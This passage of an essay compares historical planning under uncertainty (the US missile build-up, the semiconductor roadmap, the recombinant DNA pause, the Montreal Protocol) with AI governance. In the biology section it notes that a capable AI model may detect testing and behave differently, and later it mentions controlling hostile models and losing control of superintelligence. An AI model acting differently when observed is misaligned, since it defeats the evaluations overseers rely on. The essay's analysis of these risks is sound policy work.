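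This hedge resembles an adaptive plan, but it would not have worked for a country that started out equal to its rival. If the Soviet Union could prepare a site in 18 months, the American response would arrive at least eight months late. McNamara could accept the delay because he expected the United States to have about 850 ICBMs by mid-1964 and the Soviet Union to have 200 to 400.

In *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*, Taylor reported that most of the advisers who had reviewed the plan believed it already contained more missiles than they could justify on military grounds, particularly after the latest intelligence.

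Uncertainty contributed to the American excess of strategic weapons. In a December 1962 conversation, transcribed in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014), McNamara advised Kennedy to work out how many strategic weapons the country needed and then buy twice as many, because the estimates were so uncertain. In an interview published by the National Security Archive, he explained that planners had looked seven years ahead and prepared for the most the Soviet Union could build. The Soviet Union built less, and the United States ended up with more weapons than it needed. In his "Mutual Deterrence" speech (1967), McNamara said that American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and that 400 of them could destroy half of Soviet industry if they reached the Soviet Union.

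Politics also influenced the number of missiles. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later wrote that McNamara had chosen 1,000 Minutemen because Congress would find the number "acceptably large", and that McNamara could not have shown a strategic need for it. *Assured Destruction* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) quotes the passage and reports that the Air Force wanted anywhere from 2,400 to 10,000. The plans stayed large after satellites had corrected the estimates, so ignorance about existing Soviet missiles cannot be the main explanation. Uncertainty about later Soviet decisions remained, and it helped anyone who wanted more missiles for other reasons.

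Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI planners copy defence planners, who prepare for serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. They add that preparations for difficult futures often help in easier ones too. That was less true of the surplus missiles, which had few other uses and may have provoked a response.

McNamara believed that the American surplus stimulated the later Soviet build-up. In *The "Action-Reaction" Arms Race Narrative vs. Historical Realities* (2021), Trachtenberg, Dodge and Payne reject the idea that American programmes drove the arms race. They rely partly on interviews with former officials, some of whom had helped run those programmes. But they also cite a 1981 official history, which found that each country influenced the other in complicated ways and that no single explanation fits. American overbuilding may therefore have encouraged the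 Soviet build-up without being its only cause.

The intelligence agencies eventually solved their problem by counting launch sites. Satellites can also photograph AI data centres, but the pictures do not show which models a company is training or what those models can do.

### How chip makers shared a forecast

The semiconductor industry had a much better forecast. American chip makers drew up their first joint roadmap in 1992, and in 1998 they began an international version with companies in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Each edition covered about the next 15 years. Its tables listed the targets chips would have to meet each year, such as the size of their smallest features, and the equipment and materials factories would need.

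The tables used colours to show how close each requirement was to a solution. White meant manufacturers already had a solution, yellow meant they knew of one, and red meant nobody knew how to meet the requirement in a factory. Engineers called the point where whole columns turned red the "red brick wall". Rivals could discuss these problems without revealing their own products, because the roadmap described what the whole industry needed and each company found its own solutions. A supplier of factory equipment could spend ten years on a new machine, reasonably confident that several customers would want it at about the same time.

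Even this forecast needed constant revision. The industry published a new edition every two years and an update in the years between. The expected date for chips of the 130-nanometre generation moved steadily earlier:

| Edition | Expected year for 130-nanometre chips |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 2004 |
| 1997 | 2003 |
| 1999 | 2002 |
| 2001 | 2001 |

Part of the reason was that companies treated the roadmap as a pace to beat, so the shared forecast also intensified the race.

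Other predictions were too optimistic. The 2001 edition projected that processors would run at more than 10 gigahertz by 2010, but overheating kept most of them below 4. The industry had also hoped to use extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing finer circuits, in the 2000s, but it did not enter mass production until about 2019. The trend in feature size was therefore a poor guide to other measures of progress, even within the same industry.

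The last edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors came out in 2016. By then, only four companies could make the most advanced chips, down from about twenty at the start of the century, and each could plan directly with its suppliers. Shrinking a chip no longer made it faster and cheaper almost automatically, and the makers of phones and data centres wanted different improvements. The professional body IEEE has since run a broader successor.

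Like chip making, AI has regular trends, such as the growth in computing power used for training, but nobody can reliably predict from them when AI will gain particular abilities. Chip makers wanted their forecast to come true as soon as possible, while some AI planners are trying to delay what they forecast. AI companies could still borrow the format of the chip makers' forecast for safety research, using red cells to mark safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build.

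### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria, a technique called *recombinant DNA*. They usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut. One planned experiment would have inserted DNA from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Researchers could have started such work immediately, so the timing was not uncertain, but they did not know whether altered bacteria might escape and spread disease.

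In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science* that asked researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments the group found most worrying. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and adding DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safeguards that matched the estimated danger of each experiment.

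The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in June 1976 that set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. For many experiments, the guidelines also required *biological containment*, meaning the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They banned a few kinds of experiment. The guidelines were not a law, but an institution that ignored them could lose its NIH funding.

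The evidence then became more reassuring. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, specialists in infectious disease concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic, even if it carried foreign DNA. Researchers also exposed mice to bacteria carrying DNA from a mouse virus, and reported in 1979 that the DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself.

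The NIH relaxed its guidelines in 1978, 1980 and 1982. By 1982, most experiments needed only ordinary precautions, and case-by-case review had replaced the outright bans. That same year, American regulators approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, so the early restrictions had not stopped a valuable industry from developing.

The feared epidemic never came, but later evidence suggests that most of the experiments would have been safe anyway, so the pause may not have prevented a disaster. The case does show that an authority can start with strict rules and give them up when the evidence changes. The full pause lasted only seven months, which probably made it easier to accept.

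The agreement also had gaps. The NIH could not compel private companies to follow its guidelines, although many did. Asilomar's organisers left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet Union was secretly building a weapons programme that would use the same techniques.

Biologists could measure the danger by running a small, contained version of the accident they feared. This is harder with AI because a capable model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which bacteria cannot do. A reassuring test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for AI than it was for *E. coli*.

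### Ozone limits that grew stricter

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. The US National Academy of Sciences lowered its estimate of the eventual ozone loss from 16.5% in 1979 to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. A government waiting for better evidence could reasonably have concluded by 1984 that the problem was shrinking.

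In 1985, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly 40%. No model had predicted the hole, and scientists had not yet established its cause when governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. Its modest first limits required richer countries to freeze CFC use at the 1986 level in 1989, cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and halve it from mid-1998. Chemical companies expected to need at least five years to develop substitutes, and the main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years, so any response would take a long time to work.

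In case these limits were wrong, the negotiators arranged for expert panels to assess the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years from 1990. Governments could then change the limits on any chemical already in the treaty through an *adjustment*, which binds all members without a new round of ratification. They aim for consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide as a last resort. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment that each country must ratify. The adjustment procedure resembles the European Commission's power to amend its compute threshold, except that the treaty's assessments have a fixed schedule.

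Governments soon used the procedure. The table shows how much of their 1986 level of CFC use richer countries could keep under three successive versions:

| Year | Agreed in 1987 | Agreed in 1990 | Agreed in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | None, with small exemptions |
| 2000 | 50% | None | None, with small exemptions |

Better science was one reason for the change. Measurements soon linked the Antarctic hole to CFCs, and in March 1988 a large scientific review found that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. It was already developing substitutes that it could expect to sell. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help pay for the transition. Trade restrictions gave countries outside the treaty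 a reason to join.

Members have since eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying chemicals that the treaty controls. According to the 2022 scientific assessment, ozone should return to its 1980 level over most of the world by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066. Monitoring has also helped with enforcement. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

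Countries that gave up CFCs faced some extra costs, but cooperation was easier than it is on AI partly because they did not expect rivals that kept using CFCs to gain a military advantage.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

The genetic engineering rules and the Montreal Protocol had four helpful conditions in common, and AI meets them only in part:

| Condition | Genetic engineering | Ozone | AI |
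|---|---|---|---|
| A measurable signal | Infections in laboratory animals | Chemicals and ozone in the atmosphere | Tests and computing power, which measure danger poorly |
| Few actors to persuade | Laboratories that depended on a few public funders | A small number of large producers | Few leading developers and chip suppliers, but many users of open models |
| A substitute | Weakened bacteria | Other coolants and propellants | Safer designs for some uses, but few that match the most capable models |
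| Time to respond | Enough, since the danger proved small | Decades | Unknown |

AI most resembles the recombinant DNA and CFC cases in how few actors are involved. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and they depend on even fewer suppliers of advanced chips, so a government could influence most frontier development through these firms. Open models weaken this advantage because they are only months behind the most capable ones. AI companies also have more to lose from limits on their work than the biologists of 1974, who had few commercial products to protect, or DuPont, for which CFCs were a small part of a large business.

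Planners have weaker signals about AI progress than about CFCs. Anyone with the right instruments can measure CFCs in the air without a producer's permission. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models was very uncertain, and most of the evidence for it came from inside the company.

Substituting weakened bacteria let researchers continue the same work more safely. Methods for controlling a hostile model might serve a similar purpose. But if these methods make a model slower or less useful, a company will hesitate to adopt them before its rivals do.

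The time available may be the largest difference between AI and these earlier cases. The NIH issued its guidelines 23 months after Berg's letter, and governments first tightened the Montreal limits 33 months after signing the treaty. At that pace, governments starting now would finish in late 2028 or 2029. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody slows development. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median estimate, a treaty reviewed every four years could have three reviews before then. That would put AI planners a little closer to the position of London's flood planners.

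These conditions do not guarantee a good plan. The utilities of the Pacific Northwest had yearly demand figures, a cheap substitute in energy saving, and several years before the reactors were due. They failed partly because they had signed contracts that left them no affordable way to stop. Seattle could act on similar evidence because it had not yet committed. Companies that have promised to pay for computing power until 2045 may likewise resist evidence that they should slow down.

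Forecasters' interests also mattered. Bonneville was promoting the reactors while it warned of shortages, and the Air Force made the highest forecasts of Soviet missiles while it asked for more of its own. Sarma and colleagues recommend that AI forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict. Independence matters most when a particular forecast would bring the forecaster a larger budget. It is not always necessary, since chip makers wrote their own roadmaps and biologists judged the risks of their own work.

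In the two successful plans, biologists began with strict limits and relaxed them, while the ozone negotiators began with mild limits and tightened them. Starting with strict limits makes more sense when harm could be sudden and a pause is short and easy to lift. Mild limits are a better start when harm builds up gradually and industry needs time to adapt.

### What five cases cannot establish

Historians write more about spectacular successes and failures than about plans with unremarkable results, so these five cases are not a fair sample. Two successful adaptive plans are also too few to show that such plans usually work. Even if adaptive plans succeeded only half the time, two chosen at random would both succeed a quarter of the time. The evidence is weaker still because these two are famous largely for having succeeded.

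Climate policy is a counterexample. As with ozone, governments receive regular scientific assessments, and their treaties provide for later revision. Yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since the first climate assessment in 1990. For most of that period clean energy was expensive, and fossil fuels were far more important to the economy than CFCs had been. The Montreal Protocol may therefore have succeeded more because substitutes were cheap than because of its adjustment procedure.

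The cases also involve different kinds of uncertainty. Utilities and intelligence agencies had to predict how fast something would grow, which is similar to predicting AI timelines. Biologists and ozone negotiators mainly had to learn how harmful something was. Their success is better evidence about how to regulate a danger that researchers can study than about how to prepare for a development whose timing is unknown.

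Unlike these technologies, AI may soon take over the research needed to improve it. People could also recover from the mistakes in all five cases. Electricity customers paid higher bills, the United States bought missiles it did not need, and the damaged ozone layer is slowly healing. MIRI's researchers expect that people could not recover from losing control of superintelligence.
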